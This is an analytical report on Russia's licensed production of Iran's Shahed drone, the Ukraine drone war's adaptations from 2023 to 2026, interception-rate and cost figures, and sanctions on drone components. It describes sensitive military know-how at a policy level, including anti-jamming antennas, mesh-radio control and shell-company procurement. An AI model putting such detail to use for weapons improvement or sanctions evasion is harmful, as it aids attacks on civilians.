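Most of these details come from a CSIS study of wreckage, which found that the early Alabuga drones were almost identical to the Iranian ones apart from the letter on the wingtips. The Izhevsk drones differed more.

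Russia found replacements most easily where its arms industry already had experience. Under the contract, Russia paid for Iran to train Alabuga to make warheads, but it did not need that training. Alabuga planned its own production line for the spring of 2024, yet satellite images from that April showed no such plant. Alabuga had instead turned to Russian companies with decades of experience and was contracting for almost 10,000 warheads, according to *Alabuga's Shahed 136 (Geran 2) Warheads* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024).

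The engine was much harder. Russia has long lacked a good small-engine industry, and Alabuga's engineers called the engine their most complex task. Among the more than 120 questions they first sent to Iran, "the most important point" was a request for a sample engine to copy. The Institute for Science and International Security later reported that Alabuga had commissioned a building for engines in April 2024 and had begun production there.

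Iran designed the Shahed around electronic parts it could not make, so Russia also depended on imports when it took over the design. Western manufacturers, mainly American, made more than 90 per cent of the drone's computer chips and electrical components, and Russia made only four of the 130 electronic components.

The number of replaced parts is therefore a poor measure of how much know-how passed to Russia. A Geran-2 with no Iranian components still has an Iranian design, and a Russian warhead shows only that Russia could already make warheads. The repairs are better evidence. By mid-2023 Alabuga's engineers had replaced unreliable Chinese electronics, changed a defective glue and added waterproofing to the airframe. They could not have done this by following Iranian instructions, because the faults were in what Iran had supplied.

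Iran also gave Russia source code, which lets Russia change how the drone behaves without asking Iran. Armed groups that receive finished guidance units from Iran cannot do this. A state that obtained targeting software with its source code could likewise keep updating it after falling out with the supplier, if it had the programmers and the data.

### Who taught Izhevsk?

Sources disagree about where the Kupol plant at Izhevsk got its knowledge. Lamson and Notte (2025), in *The Pendulum Swings Back*, a study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, say that Iran's transfers of production technology made this second plant possible. Seltzer and Caves (2024), in *Alabuga Drone Plant*, cite the US Treasury as saying that Kupol's drone, the Garpiya, is designed and produced in China in coordination with the Russian company.

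Both could be partly true. Kupol's Garpiya closely resembles the Shahed-136 and uses many Chinese parts, including a Chinese version of the engine. But the leaked contracts that C4ADS analysed were with Alabuga, a separate company with a different owner. If Kupol worked from Iranian drawings, the design had spread beyond the licensed customer within about a year. If it worked mainly from captured or purchased drones with Chinese help, copying the Shahed was easier than the price of the licence suggests.

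### Iran's bargaining position

In 2022 Iran could dictate many of the terms. It insisted on payment in dollars or gold rather than roubles. It also sent Alabuga some smaller Shahed-131s that the factory did not want, and many of them were broken, according to The Washington Post's source. Russia bargained the price down by almost half, but had to agree to a much larger order in return.

That advantage lasted about a year. Lamson and Notte conclude that Russia's reliance on Iran peaked in late 2022 and 2023 and then declined. Russia had its own production lines, and from autumn 2023 Ukrainian investigators found more and more Russian parts in the wreckage. China became a key source of components. North Korea, which supplied artillery shells and missiles, became a more important foreign supplier than Iran for the wider war. Lamson and Notte say Russia might still want Iranian help with the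 jet-powered Shahed-238, but they found no sign of a new drone contract for the period after 2025.

McAuliffe, writing in early 2026, sees a larger continuing role for Iran than Lamson and Notte do, and thinks it almost certainly still helps Russia obtain foreign components. Her argument is about Iran's trading networks, while theirs draws on the parts in the drones. Iran may remain useful as a broker after losing its importance as a manufacturer, but Russia can replace a broker more easily than it could replace the only owner of a working design.

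### What Iran gained and lost

Iran's clearest gain was money. Alabuga's project manager said some aspects of the project cost more than $2 billion, with over half going to Iran. McAuliffe estimates that Iran earned between $1 billion and $1.75 billion from the deal. Some of it came as gold. The April 2023 contract covers about two tonnes, which would have been worth roughly $120 million at the price in the other documents, far less than the $1.8 billion in gold claimed online.

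Iran may not have been paid in full. The contract included a final payment of $500 million once Alabuga had made 6,000 drones. A Western intelligence official told CNN that Iranian companies, including Sahara Thunder, had complained of missing payments, though CNN could not verify this.

Russia also supplied weapons and expertise. Iran received Yak-130 training aircraft in 2023, and later armoured vehicles, sniper rifles and, reportedly, electronic warfare equipment. Iran also learned how its drones performed against Western air defences and jamming, which it could not have tested on that scale itself. But Lamson and Notte found no reliable reports that Russia had delivered the Su-35 fighters it had agreed to sell, and reports about new air defence systems contradicted one another. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Russia condemned the attack but gave no sign of supplying weapons.

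Iran lost control of its most successful weapon once Alabuga could make the drone. Russia no longer needed to buy it from Iran and could redesign it without asking. According to the CNN report, the extent of the Russian changes surprised the Iranians. Russia could also become a rival exporter, and perhaps a supplier to Iran.

Iran probably could not have kept its advantage for long by refusing to license the design. Russia already had complete drones, and its technicians had proposed copying one. A refusal would have delayed Russia in the middle of a war, and Russia paid the $1.75 billion largely to avoid that delay. The Houthis have no arms industry to take over the work, and they still depend on Iran. How long a supplier keeps its influence depends heavily on what the recipient could already make.

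## 2023 to 2026: drones and air defence adapt to each other in Ukraine

Once Russia was making its own version of the Shahed, it could alter the drone whenever Ukraine found a way to stop it, and Ukraine could alter its defences in return. This contest is unusually well documented because Ukrainian technicians examine the wreckage and the Ukrainian military publishes counts of the drones Russia launches and the drones Ukraine stops. Analysts can use these records to date most of the changes and estimate roughly how long each side took to respond.

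Russia launched about 130 Shahed-type drones a week before September 2024 and about 1,100 a week at the peak six months later, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) puts the 2025 total at more than 54,000 launches, including decoys.

Ukraine could not spend an expensive missile on each drone, so it built a cheaper defence. Tens of thousands of acoustic sensors detect engine noise, and DELTA, a shared software system, helps commanders track the drones and decide who should respond. Mobile teams shoot at the drones with heavy machine guns, and electronic warfare units disrupt their satellite navigation.

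### Jamming and satellite antennas

Satellite signals are faint by the time they reach a drone, so a jammer on the ground can drown them out. Russia responded mainly by using antennas with several elements, which can detect a signal's direction and reject interference from that direction. According to CSIS, an antenna with four elements can resist three sources of interference, and one with eight can resist seven. Adding elements therefore forces the defender to use more jammers in more places.

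The Iranian receiver and the Russian one that replaced it in mid-2023 both had four antenna elements. Ukraine gained an advantage for a time, as its monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May. What appears to be a Russian technical report, which a Ukrainian analyst posted on Telegram, attributed the rise to a flaw in a new eight-element antenna. CSIS could not establish whether Gerans carried that antenna at the time, so the flaw may not be the whole explanation.

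By January 2025, eight months after Ukraine's interception rate peaked, Gerans had a different eight-element antenna from a Chinese supplier. The same supplier's 16-element version appeared by March, and a new Chinese 16-element design followed in June. By the end of the year the Izhevsk factory was fitting a Russian-made 16-element antenna.

More drones began to get through in the same months. By Anokhin's count, about 3 per cent of launched drones hit something in January and February 2025, 9 per cent in March and almost 16 per cent in April. Anokhin attributes the rise partly to the 16-element antennas, live cameras and a choice of targets closer to Russian territory. Larger raids cannot explain the April figure, because Russia launched 42 per cent fewer drones than in March and scored almost the same number of hits. A change in the proportion of decoys might explain some of the rise,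 but official figures did not separate decoys from attack drones until September 2025.

CSIS argues that Russia added antenna elements in response to each improvement in Ukrainian jamming. That is plausible, but CSIS gives dates for the Russian changes and not for the new Ukrainian jammers, so nobody can calculate the delay between the two with much confidence. The added elements did not defeat jamming. In early 2026 a Ukrainian air force official claimed that electronic warfare still neutralised nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks.

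### From a taped-on modem to live control

The first Gerans could not report back to their launch crews. In November 2023 Ukrainian forces found one with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. CSIS thinks students at Alabuga's technical college may have built it. Ukrainian analysts believed it sent the drone's position over Ukraine's phone network, so the Russians could see where they lost contact with the drone and infer where air defences were. Several months later another drone carried a modem and a camera.

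The modem took more than a year to become normal equipment. Ukrainian military intelligence reported standard communication units in early 2025, and by June almost all Gerans had one, still taped to the outside. By the end of 2025, the factories were building the modem into the drone's body.

Russia dropped other experiments. In September 2024 Ukrainian media reported a downed Geran with a Starlink satellite-internet terminal on board, but Starlink never became standard. CSIS treats such one-off experiments as part of a method in which engineers try something on a few drones and keep what works. It does not say why Russia dropped Starlink.

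The larger change came in the summer of 2025, when Russia began fitting its drones with mesh radios. Each drone in a mesh network relays its neighbours' signals, so a command from Russia can travel along a chain of aircraft to one far inside Ukraine. If Ukraine shoots down one drone in the chain, the message can take another route, provided enough others are nearby. Some Gerans flew in circles to act as relays. Because the network works only with many drones, Russia had to equip the fleet quickly, and by early 2026 Gerans of every series carried the radios.

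A Geran fitted with a camera and a mesh radio lets an operator watch live video, look for a target and redirect the drone in flight. Relays remove much of the range limit that Luftlage attributed to a loitering munition's radio link, so a Geran with this equipment is in effect a loitering munition that can cross a country.

Anokhin notes that live control also requires special equipment and trained operators, and thinks this may be one reason why launches stopped growing. Launches averaged about 5,300 a month from June to December 2025. He also suggests that factories had reached their limit or were short of parts. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* found a similar plateau, with 15 to 20 per cent of Shaheds hitting.

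Russia's first widespread solution for drones that could not detect targets was to add a human operator, who still chose what to strike. Image-based navigation and autonomous targeting, which would remove the need for a link to the operator, developed separately.

### Cheap interceptor drones

Ukraine's most effective defence against the propeller-driven Geran was a small FPV drone that Ukrainian companies adapted so a pilot could chase the Geran and destroy it in the air. A typical model costs about $2,300, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

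Ukraine showed in 2025 that interceptors worked in combat but used them on a large scale only in 2026, according to *A war of drones*, a data study by the Ukrainian outlet Texty (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Interceptor crews flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March than in February. By May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types.

In 2025 Russian engineers mounted air-to-air missiles on a few Gerans to threaten pursuing helicopters and interceptors, and within four months other Gerans were carrying dummy missiles. In May 2026 Russia launched almost 7,500 drones, the highest monthly total of the war, including 2,500 in the week from 11 to 17 May. At its best, Ukraine still stopped about 95 per cent.

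Launches then fell below 6,000 in June and below 5,000 in July. Harasym and colleagues read the drop as a sign that Ukraine had gained the upper hand. Kyle Glen, a researcher at the Centre for Information Resilience, told The Kyiv Independent that launches fell because Russia was switching to jet-powered drones, which cost more and are harder to build. CSIS likewise reports that Russia cut drone output while it reorganised its production lines. High interception rates may have led Russia to make the switch, and so indirectly caused the drop, but the lower numbers alone do not show that Russia was running out of drones.

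### Jet engines

An Iranian-made jet drone, the Shahed-238, appeared over Ukraine in January 2024. A year later, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia was setting up its own production. Russia's version, the Geran-3, reached about 480 kilometres an hour, but it kept the old airframe, which was too weak for such speeds.

Russia therefore redesigned the aircraft. The Geran-4 has a stronger version of the triangular wing, and the Geran-5 looks more like a cruise missile. Both entered service in 2026, and in August Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3. It also estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 of the two new models a month, more than its output of the propeller-driven Geran-2.

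The Geran-2 flies at up to 185 kilometres an hour, the Geran-4 at up to 500 and the Geran-5 at up to 600. A defender who detects a drone 50 kilometres away has about 16 minutes to stop a Geran-2 but only six to stop a Geran-4. The faster drones can also outrun ordinary interceptors. Altman (2026), in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*, adds altitude as a second reason the cheap interceptors struggled.

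Russia launched about 300 jet drones in June 2026 and about 1,500 in July, according to an adviser to Ukraine's president quoted in Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down*. By late September the month's total had reached 2,730. For October, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives 6,473 launches and 4,859 drones destroyed, with interception rates of 66 per cent for jets and 89 per cent for the rest. Together, these figures imply a further rise, with jets making up about 60 per cent of the drones launched, or some 3,900.

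The June figure is less certain. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry official as saying that jets were then around 15 per cent of the drones, but 300 out of nearly 6,000 is about 5 per cent. The official may have left out decoys or meant only particular raids. Either way, jets went from a small minority to a majority within about four months.

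Russia also began sending small groups of jet-powered drones towards Kyiv around the clock instead of mainly at night. On 27 August the city had 13 air-raid alerts that lasted 15 hours in total. Pahulych reports in *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* that operators steer some of these drones remotely against energy and transport targets, so the jet engine did not replace the earlier work on radio links.

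An engineer on an interceptor programme told The Kyiv Independent that jet-powered drones had arrived slowly enough for his team to prepare, and that it already had prototypes fast enough to catch them. Harasym and colleagues nevertheless blame Ukraine's military and political leaders for failing to foresee the threat. Both accounts can be right, because prototypes stop few drones until factories make thousands of copies. An unnamed official cited by Meduza said that Ukraine had only a few hundred suitable interceptors at the end of August.

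Ukraine's defence against jet-powered drones then improved month by month. Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of them in September and 66 per cent in October. In the week of 22 to 28 November it shot down 871 of 1,126, or 77 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news summary *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026). On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 per cent or more, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

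Much of that improvement came from fighter aircraft. In mid-October President Volodymyr Zelensky said that aircraft accounted for over half of the jet drones Ukraine brought down (Fornusek, 2026, *Over half of Russian jet-powered drones downed by Ukraine's aircraft, Zelensky says*). Drapatyi credited F-16s alone with 40 per cent in December. Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor drone had entered service on 21 August, but three months later the country still relied heavily on expensive aircraft.

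Russia seems undeterred by the rising losses. Zelensky said that Russian internal documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

### How long each adaptation took

| Adaptation | First seen in Ukraine | In wide use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone modem (Russia) | November 2023 | June 2025 | 19 months |
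| Mesh radio (Russia) | Summer 2025 | Early 2026 | About half a year |
| Jet engine (Russia) | January 2024 | July 2026 | 30 months |
| Interceptor drones (Ukraine) | 2025 | Spring 2026 | About a year |

CSIS's dates suggest that changes across the whole Russian fleet took months or years, although CSIS writes that battlefield feedback drives Russian production decisions in weeks rather than years. Small changes came fast, such as the new antennas that appeared two or three months apart in early 2025. A function that needed new equipment across the fleet took six to eighteen months, and a new engine that also needed a new airframe took two and a half years. The dates probably understate the delays, since they record when Ukrainian forces first found each device in wreckage, and engineers must have started work on it earlier.

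Russia's mesh radios spread much faster than its phone modems, probably because factories had already learned how to add communications equipment from installing the modems. Installing the radios widely was also more urgent, because a few of them were of little use.

According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Ukraine approved two or three new drone models a day in 2026, while Russia picked a few designs and made them in large numbers. Ukraine's variety of designs produced the cheap interceptor, and having fast prototypes early should have been an advantage against jets. The shortage at the end of August shows the drawback of a system that is better at starting designs than at mass-producing one. Russia had a similar problem, since the jet engine it first used in January 2024 mattered little until it had an airframe and a production line to match.

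### What the interception rates count

Published rates for the same drones can differ by 20 percentage points or more, mainly because people count different things.

| Period | Drones counted | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to December 2024 | Nearly all one-way attack drones, decoys included | About 90% | CSIS |
| February 2024 | Gerans | 77% | CSIS |
| May 2024 | Gerans | 97% | CSIS |
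| December 2025 | All, decoys included | 83% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | Attack drones only | 71% | Anokhin |
| Winter 2026 | Propeller-driven Shaheds | 95–98% | Meduza |
| 27 August 2026 | All | 88% | Meduza |
| 31 August 2026 | All | 79% | Meduza |
| September 2026 | Jets | 55% | Fenbert |
| October 2026 | Jets | 66% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| October 2026 | Propeller-driven Shaheds | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
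| 22–28 November 2026 | Jets | 77% | h.ua |
| 22–28 November 2026 | All others, decoys included | 91% | h.ua |
| Early December 2026 | Jets | At least 80% | Fenbert |
| Early December 2026 | Propeller-driven Shaheds | 95–100% | Fenbert |

Decoys distort the interception rate most, because stopping one raises the rate without preventing much damage. Russia launches cheap drones such as the Gerbera and the Parodiya to distract the defenders, and about 40 per cent of its launches in late 2025 were decoys. Anokhin therefore calculates the hit rate with and without them. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones and scored 886 hits, which is 17 per cent of all launches but 29 per cent of the 3,065 attack drones. The higher figure assumes that no decoy hit anything, but some decoys carry small warheads, so the true share for attack drones lies between the two, probably close to 29 per cent.

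Officials also use the word "stopped" loosely. The General Staff counts drones that its forces shot down together with those they "suppressed", or threw off course with electronic warfare, though a jammed drone can still crash into a building. A drone that nobody stopped may also have run out of fuel or fallen in a field rather than hit a target. Anokhin's table avoids this second problem by counting recorded hits, but it then treats every drone without one as an interception.

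The interception rate on a single day is a poor guide to the rate for the month. Ukraine's air force reported that it shot down or jammed 84 per cent of the jet-powered drones in a daytime raid at the end of September, although the rate for the month was about 55 per cent, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). In late October, the rate for the Geran-4 alone was nearly 60 per cent, and up to 80 per cent in some attacks, according to Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (2026).

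The rate of 95 to 98 per cent for propeller-driven Shaheds in the winter of 2026 is hard to reconcile with Anokhin's figure of 17 per cent of all drones hitting in December 2025. The defence would have had to improve greatly within weeks, before Ukraine had increased its use of interceptors. The 95 per cent peak that The Kyiv Independent reports for around May 2026 is easier to believe. Drapatyi's 95 to 100 per cent in December is also higher than the 89 and 91 per cent his military had recently published, and he said the result depended on the weather.

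All of these counts come from one side in the war, even those a research institute has analysed. Ukraine's military has reasons to report both success, which reassures the public, and failure, which supports its requests for missiles. It has published a figure as low as 55 per cent, which suggests that it is not simply inflating the numbers. Russia publishes less. Its defence ministry said that it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026 but, as *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) points out, gives no total for launches, so nobody can calculate a Russian interception rate.

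Owl Insight counted 6,421 drones in Russian attacks in the same month, of which Ukraine stopped 82 per cent. In the newest weekly report, for 28 November to 4 December, Ukraine stopped the same share of more than 1,750 drones, over two-thirds of which were jets, according to the Belarusian news site Хартия'97's *Генштаб ВСУ раскрыл, какой процент российских дронов обезврежен за неделю* (2026). The overall rate is almost the same as in December 2025, although the two counts treat missing drones differently. Over that year, Ukraine largely solved the problem of propeller-driven Gerans, and Russia replaced many of them with jets.

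Harm can increase even when the rate is steady. Fenbert reports that the United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025. Ballistic missiles caused part of that increase, and the drones that get through may now carry heavier warheads. The Iranian original carried a warhead of about 54 kilograms, and Alabuga has since fitted some Gerans with warheads of about 90 kilograms.

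### What each arriving drone costs Russia

Cost exchange compares what an attack costs the attacker with what stopping it costs the defender. For the attacker, the useful figure is the price of each drone that gets through:

**cost per arriving drone = unit cost ÷ (1 − interception rate)**

If defenders stop 90 per cent of drones, Russia has to launch ten for one to arrive. At the $35,000 per drone that CSIS assumes, those ten cost $350,000, which matches CSIS's estimate of the cost per target struck. At Ukrainian intelligence's figure of $70,000 per drone, they cost $700,000.

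| Interception rate | At $35,000 a drone | At $70,000 a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (February 2024) | $152,000 | $304,000 |
| 88% (27 August 2026) | $292,000 | $583,000 |
| 95% (about May 2026) | $700,000 | $1.4 million |
| 97% (May 2024) | $1.17 million | $2.33 million |

Raising the interception rate from 77 to 88 per cent roughly doubles Russia's cost per arriving drone, and raising it from 88 to 97 per cent quadruples it. CSIS estimated that Russia's most cost-effective missile, the Kh-22, cost about $1 million per target struck. A $35,000 drone stops being cheaper than that once defenders intercept more than 96.5 per cent of drones, and a $70,000 drone once they intercept more than 93 per cent. Ukraine's interception rate was above 93 per cent in the spring of 2026, which may help to explain why Russia was willing to rebuild its production lines.

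The comparison with missiles leaves out payload. A Kh-22 carries about 1,000 kilograms of explosive, roughly twenty times as much as a Shahed, so missiles are far cheaper per kilogram delivered. But Russia has fewer missiles than drones, and drones are also useful for keeping defenders busy while missiles come through. Anokhin found that large raids, which usually accompanied missiles, had some of the lowest hit rates. On the night of 26 December 2025, fewer than 5 per cent of 519 drones hit anything. A calculation based only on hits would count that raid as a failure even if it helped the missiles get through.

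Accounting for decoys also changes the estimated cost per hit. In December 2025 Russia used about 3.5 attack drones and 2.3 decoys for each hit. At $35,000 per attack drone, that is about $121,000 plus the price of the decoys. Treating all the drones as full-price Shaheds gives about $203,000.

By the same formula, a jet was the better buy for Russia in October if it cost less than about three times as much as a propeller-driven drone, because 34% of jets got past the defences, compared with 11% of propeller-driven drones. The Kyiv Independent's engineer called the jets significantly more expensive but gave no price. The late November figures lower the limit to about two and a half times, though the propeller group then included decoys. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counted 255 jets that Ukraine failed to shoot down that week and roughly 70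 other drones that it failed to stop.

### What each interception costs Ukraine

The cost of shooting down a drone depends on the weapon used. Interceptor drones cost $2,300 each, so Ukraine could use 15 of them on one $35,000 Geran and still spend less than Russia. A missile fired from a NASAMS, a Western ground-based launcher, costs slightly over $1 million, about as much as 28 Gerans. A Patriot missile costs more than $3 million. These prices leave out pilots, sensors and radars, which Ukraine has to pay for even on quiet nights. They also leave out the damage a drone could do, so a defender may sensibly fire a $1 million missile at a cheap drone heading for a power station worth many times more.

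The cost of air defence depends on the weapons used, which is why two CSIS studies can seem to disagree. One concluded that the United States was spending more to shoot down drones than its opponents spent on them, because it relied on expensive missiles. The other found that Ukraine had kept the cost exchange favourable, although it had used up many of its Western interceptors in doing so. Ukraine could keep using machine guns, jamming and cheap interceptors against propeller-driven drones, but jet-powered drones pushed it back towards fighter aircraft and their missiles.

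Missile supply may become a problem before money does. On Owl Insight's figures, Russia launched about 2,800 jets in November. If Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of them and F-16s made 40 per cent of those kills, using one missile per kill, the pilots would have needed roughly 860 missiles that month. A CSIS study of strikes up to December 2024 reported that American factories were then producing 137 AIM-9Xs, one common type, a month. F-16s also have a cannon and can carry other weapons, so the real demand is probably lower. But Drapatyi said in December that Ukraine was having trouble getting air-to-air missiles for both its F-16s and its MiGs.

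Ukraine's solution is to make the faster interceptor drones in large numbers. The engineer said his team's new prototypes cost little more than the models already in production. If that remains true in mass production, the defender's cost per kill could fall to thousands of dollars again, unless the faster interceptors miss so often that Ukraine has to send many after each jet.

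## 2009 to 2026: sanctions, seizures and war against the supply

Governments were trying to stop Iran and its allies from building drones long before Ukraine built interceptors to shoot them down. They have blocked sales of parts, punished the firms that trade in them, seized cargo and, in 2025 and 2026, bombed factories. The engine is a good test of these efforts because it determines a drone's range and payload and is the largest part that armed groups have to import.

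### A German engine, an Iranian copy and a Chinese copy

In the 1990s Iran negotiated to buy the Seeker, a South African surveillance drone. The talks broke down, and Iran developed a similar aircraft, the Ababil-3. The Seeker ran on the L550E, a small piston engine from the German company Limbach. The Century Foundation reports that businessmen linked to the Revolutionary Guards spent years trying to buy the engine, and that Germany and other Western governments repeatedly blocked them. In 2009 German authorities discovered that Iranian buyers had bought about sixty of the engines under a false civilian label.

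By then Iran was already working on a substitute. Around 2008 Mado, an Iranian motorcycle manufacturer, began making drone parts, and it later supplied the MD550, a copy of the Limbach engine. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cites reports that Iran worked from a Limbach engine it had captured in 2006. It also dates Mado's founding to 2013, possibly because Mado's chief executive registered two companies in Hong Kong that year.

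Not long after those registrations, a Chinese company, Beijing Micropilot, began selling its own version of the engine, also called MD550. The Century Foundation could not establish whether Mado and Micropilot have a formal relationship, but Micropilot has copied several other Mado engines. A Chinese businessman had bought Limbach, the original engine's maker, in 2011 and moved it to China. Within a few years of the 2009 case, Iran no longer needed a German export licence for the original engine or either copy.

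The MD550 engine now powers both the Shahed-136 and the Geran-2. The United States has sanctioned Mado, Micropilot and Limbach for supplying Iran and Russia, but this has had little effect on supply. Almost all Iranian one-way attack drones that originally used European engines now use Iranian or Chinese ones.

The German controls delayed Iran's copy of the engine, perhaps by around a decade. Iran began trying to buy the engine in the mid-1990s or soon after and had no copy until about 2008. The delay mainly held back the Ababil-3, since the Shahed-136 came much later. Iran eventually had more engine capacity than it could use. According to leaked notes from a Russian delegation's visit in November 2022, cited in CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution*, it could make about 5,000 Shahed-136 engines a year but only 500 airframes.

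Jet engines may be following the same course. Takshashila lists a Czech-made turbojet in the Shahed-238, while Kasapoğlu's Hudson Institute report, *Between Attrition and Adaptation*, finds Chinese jet engines in Russia's Geran family.

### How far sanctions lag behind: the PKGB case

Pishtazan Kavosh Gostar Boshra (PKGB) is an Iranian company that buys drone parts abroad. In 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned it for buying engines and other components worth tens of millions of dollars. Such sanctions freeze a firm's assets in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it. Foreign banks that need access to dollars usually avoid sanctioned firms too.

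PKGB set up anonymous companies in Hong Kong to buy on its behalf. The Treasury sanctioned those companies in February 2024, but by then PKGB had created three more. In February 2025 the Treasury sanctioned six firms in Hong Kong and China that bought for PKGB, according to Takshashila. The Century Foundation infers from this pattern that PKGB has almost certainly replaced them since.

Criminal cases have often been slower. The first four rows below come from a list of mostly missile-related cases that Croucher (2026) compiled for Newsweek in *How Iran can still build missiles*.

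| What Iran was buying | Period | American response | Delay after the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed camera useful in missile tests | 2005–09 | Charges unsealed in 2023 | 14 years |
| Carbon fibre | 2007–13 | Guilty plea in 2019 | 6 years |
| Electronics | 2007–20 | Charges in January 2024 | About 4 years |
| Graphite for missile nose tips | 2019–22 | Charges in May 2023 | About 1 year |
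| Drone parts, through PKGB's first replacement firms | After 2019 | Sanctions in February 2024 | Still trading; up to 5 years after they began |
| Drone parts, through its next firms | By February 2024 | Sanctions in 2025 | Still trading; about 1 year after they began |

Prosecutors can keep charges sealed for years, so investigators may have worked faster than the camera case suggests. More recent delays are shorter, but opening a company takes far less time than investigating one. A Western official told The Century Foundation that American authorities watch PKGB itself closely and that the difficulty is small firms nobody has identified yet.

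The list understates what enforcement achieves because it leaves out purchases that officials prevented quietly. It does include one success, in which the United States stopped the later attempts to buy carbon fibre. But by May 2025 the Treasury was sanctioning an Iranian effort to make carbon fibre at home, along with the Chinese suppliers to that effort. Iran had responded to a blocked import by working on its own version, as it had with the engine.

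### Seized cargo and the Zehri network

In 2009 European and Israeli forces boarded three ships that were linked to Iran's state shipping line and carrying weapons allegedly meant for Hamas and Hezbollah. The line renamed its ships, registered them in other countries and hid their ownership behind new companies. Various authorities have since sanctioned the line and these companies at least two hundred times.

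Seizures work best against whole weapons on suspicious ships. Parts travel in ordinary containers, and customs officers inspect about 3.7 per cent of these in America and about 1.5 per cent in Europe. Even off Yemen, patrols looking for Iranian arms probably caught at most a fifth of the traffic.

The case of Fadel Zehri, a Lebanese man from a family loyal to Hezbollah, shows how much can get past these checks. In 2022 he and a partner set up a company in Barcelona. According to Spanish authorities, he hid the scale of his purchases by using other people's identities. Spanish and German investigators believe he bought enough engines and other parts for 1,500 to 2,000 drones, roughly the number of attack drones Hezbollah was thought to have before 2023.

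In October 2024 a drone hit a retirement home in Herzliya, Israel, and Israeli investigators recovered its engine from the wreckage. They and European police traced the engine through the supply chain to Zehri, and in March 2026 a German court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. The investigators' estimate covers what he bought, and they may have stopped some of it before it reached Lebanon. But the network had operated for about two years without a customs check exposing it, and investigators found it only after the Herzliya strike.

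The tracing in the Zehri case worked because someone in the supply chain had kept records. The Chinese maker of the first Qasef engines, by contrast, could not name every buyer. As more engines come from firms like it, such tracing will probably become harder.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial states created in 1987, now has 35 members. Category I includes complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much, and members start from a strong presumption against selling anything in this category. Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload, and members decide on those sales case by case.

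| Drone | Approximate range | Approximate payload | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-149 (large, returns to base) | 4,000 km | 500 kg | Category I |
| Shahed-136 | 1,000–2,500 km | 20–50 kg | Category II |
| Shahed-131 | 900 km | 20 kg | Category II |
| Qasef-1 (Houthi) | 200 km | Small | Below the range threshold |

A Shahed-136 weighs about 200 kilograms in total, so it is far too light to carry the Category I payload. It falls well within Category II, but that has had little practical effect. Iran and China are not members of the regime. Russia is, but the regime governs only what members export, so it did not prevent Russia from importing the drone and the factory.

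The thresholds do not account for quantity, although the Shahed does its damage by arriving in large numbers. They also do not account for autonomy, since adding autonomous targeting to a drone changes neither its range nor its payload.

### Controls on parts

Most of a Shahed's components are ordinary commercial goods, so restricting their supply depends on national controls over dual-use components. These controls differ mainly in how far they apply after a part's first sale. CSIS explains that American controls still apply when an item is resold abroad, so a distributor in Dubai needs American permission to resell a controlled American part to Iran. European and Japanese controls generally stop applying once the goods enter the first country that receives them.

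Until 2026 much of Iran's trade passed through the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, re-exports made up 95 per cent of the Emirates' direct non-oil exports to Iran. Emirati authorities enforce UN sanctions but usually not American or European ones. Wolf-Christian Paes, an IISS researcher who contributed to the Century study, said in DW's *How drones transformed Iran's relationships with its proxies* (2026) that China, Russia and Oman had made no real attempt to control the movement of dual-use goods.

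The origin of the parts is less certain than their route. According to the leaked Alabuga documents, American manufacturers make most of the electronics, while Kasapoğlu says China supplies more than 60 per cent of them. He notes that both can be true because Chinese distributors resell many components made by American, European and Japanese companies.

CSIS therefore recommends copying the European Union's measures against Russia, which have no equivalent for Iran. Since December 2023, European exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts. In April 2026 the EU banned the sale of some machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan because it feared they would end up in Russia.

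The most promising target may be factory equipment. Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal parts precisely, and each one needs an electronic controller. CSIS estimates that the Japanese company Fanuc makes the controllers on 50 to 60 per cent of these machines worldwide, and that Germany's Siemens makes those on another 20 to 25 per cent. Chinese toolmakers who sell to Iran also use them. Japan and Germany could restrict these sales if their export controls still applied after a controller was built into a Chinese machine. CSIS warns that such rules can lead foreign firms to redesign their products without the controlled part. The history of the Limbach engine suggests that this risk is serious, although a precision controller is harder to copy than a small piston engine.

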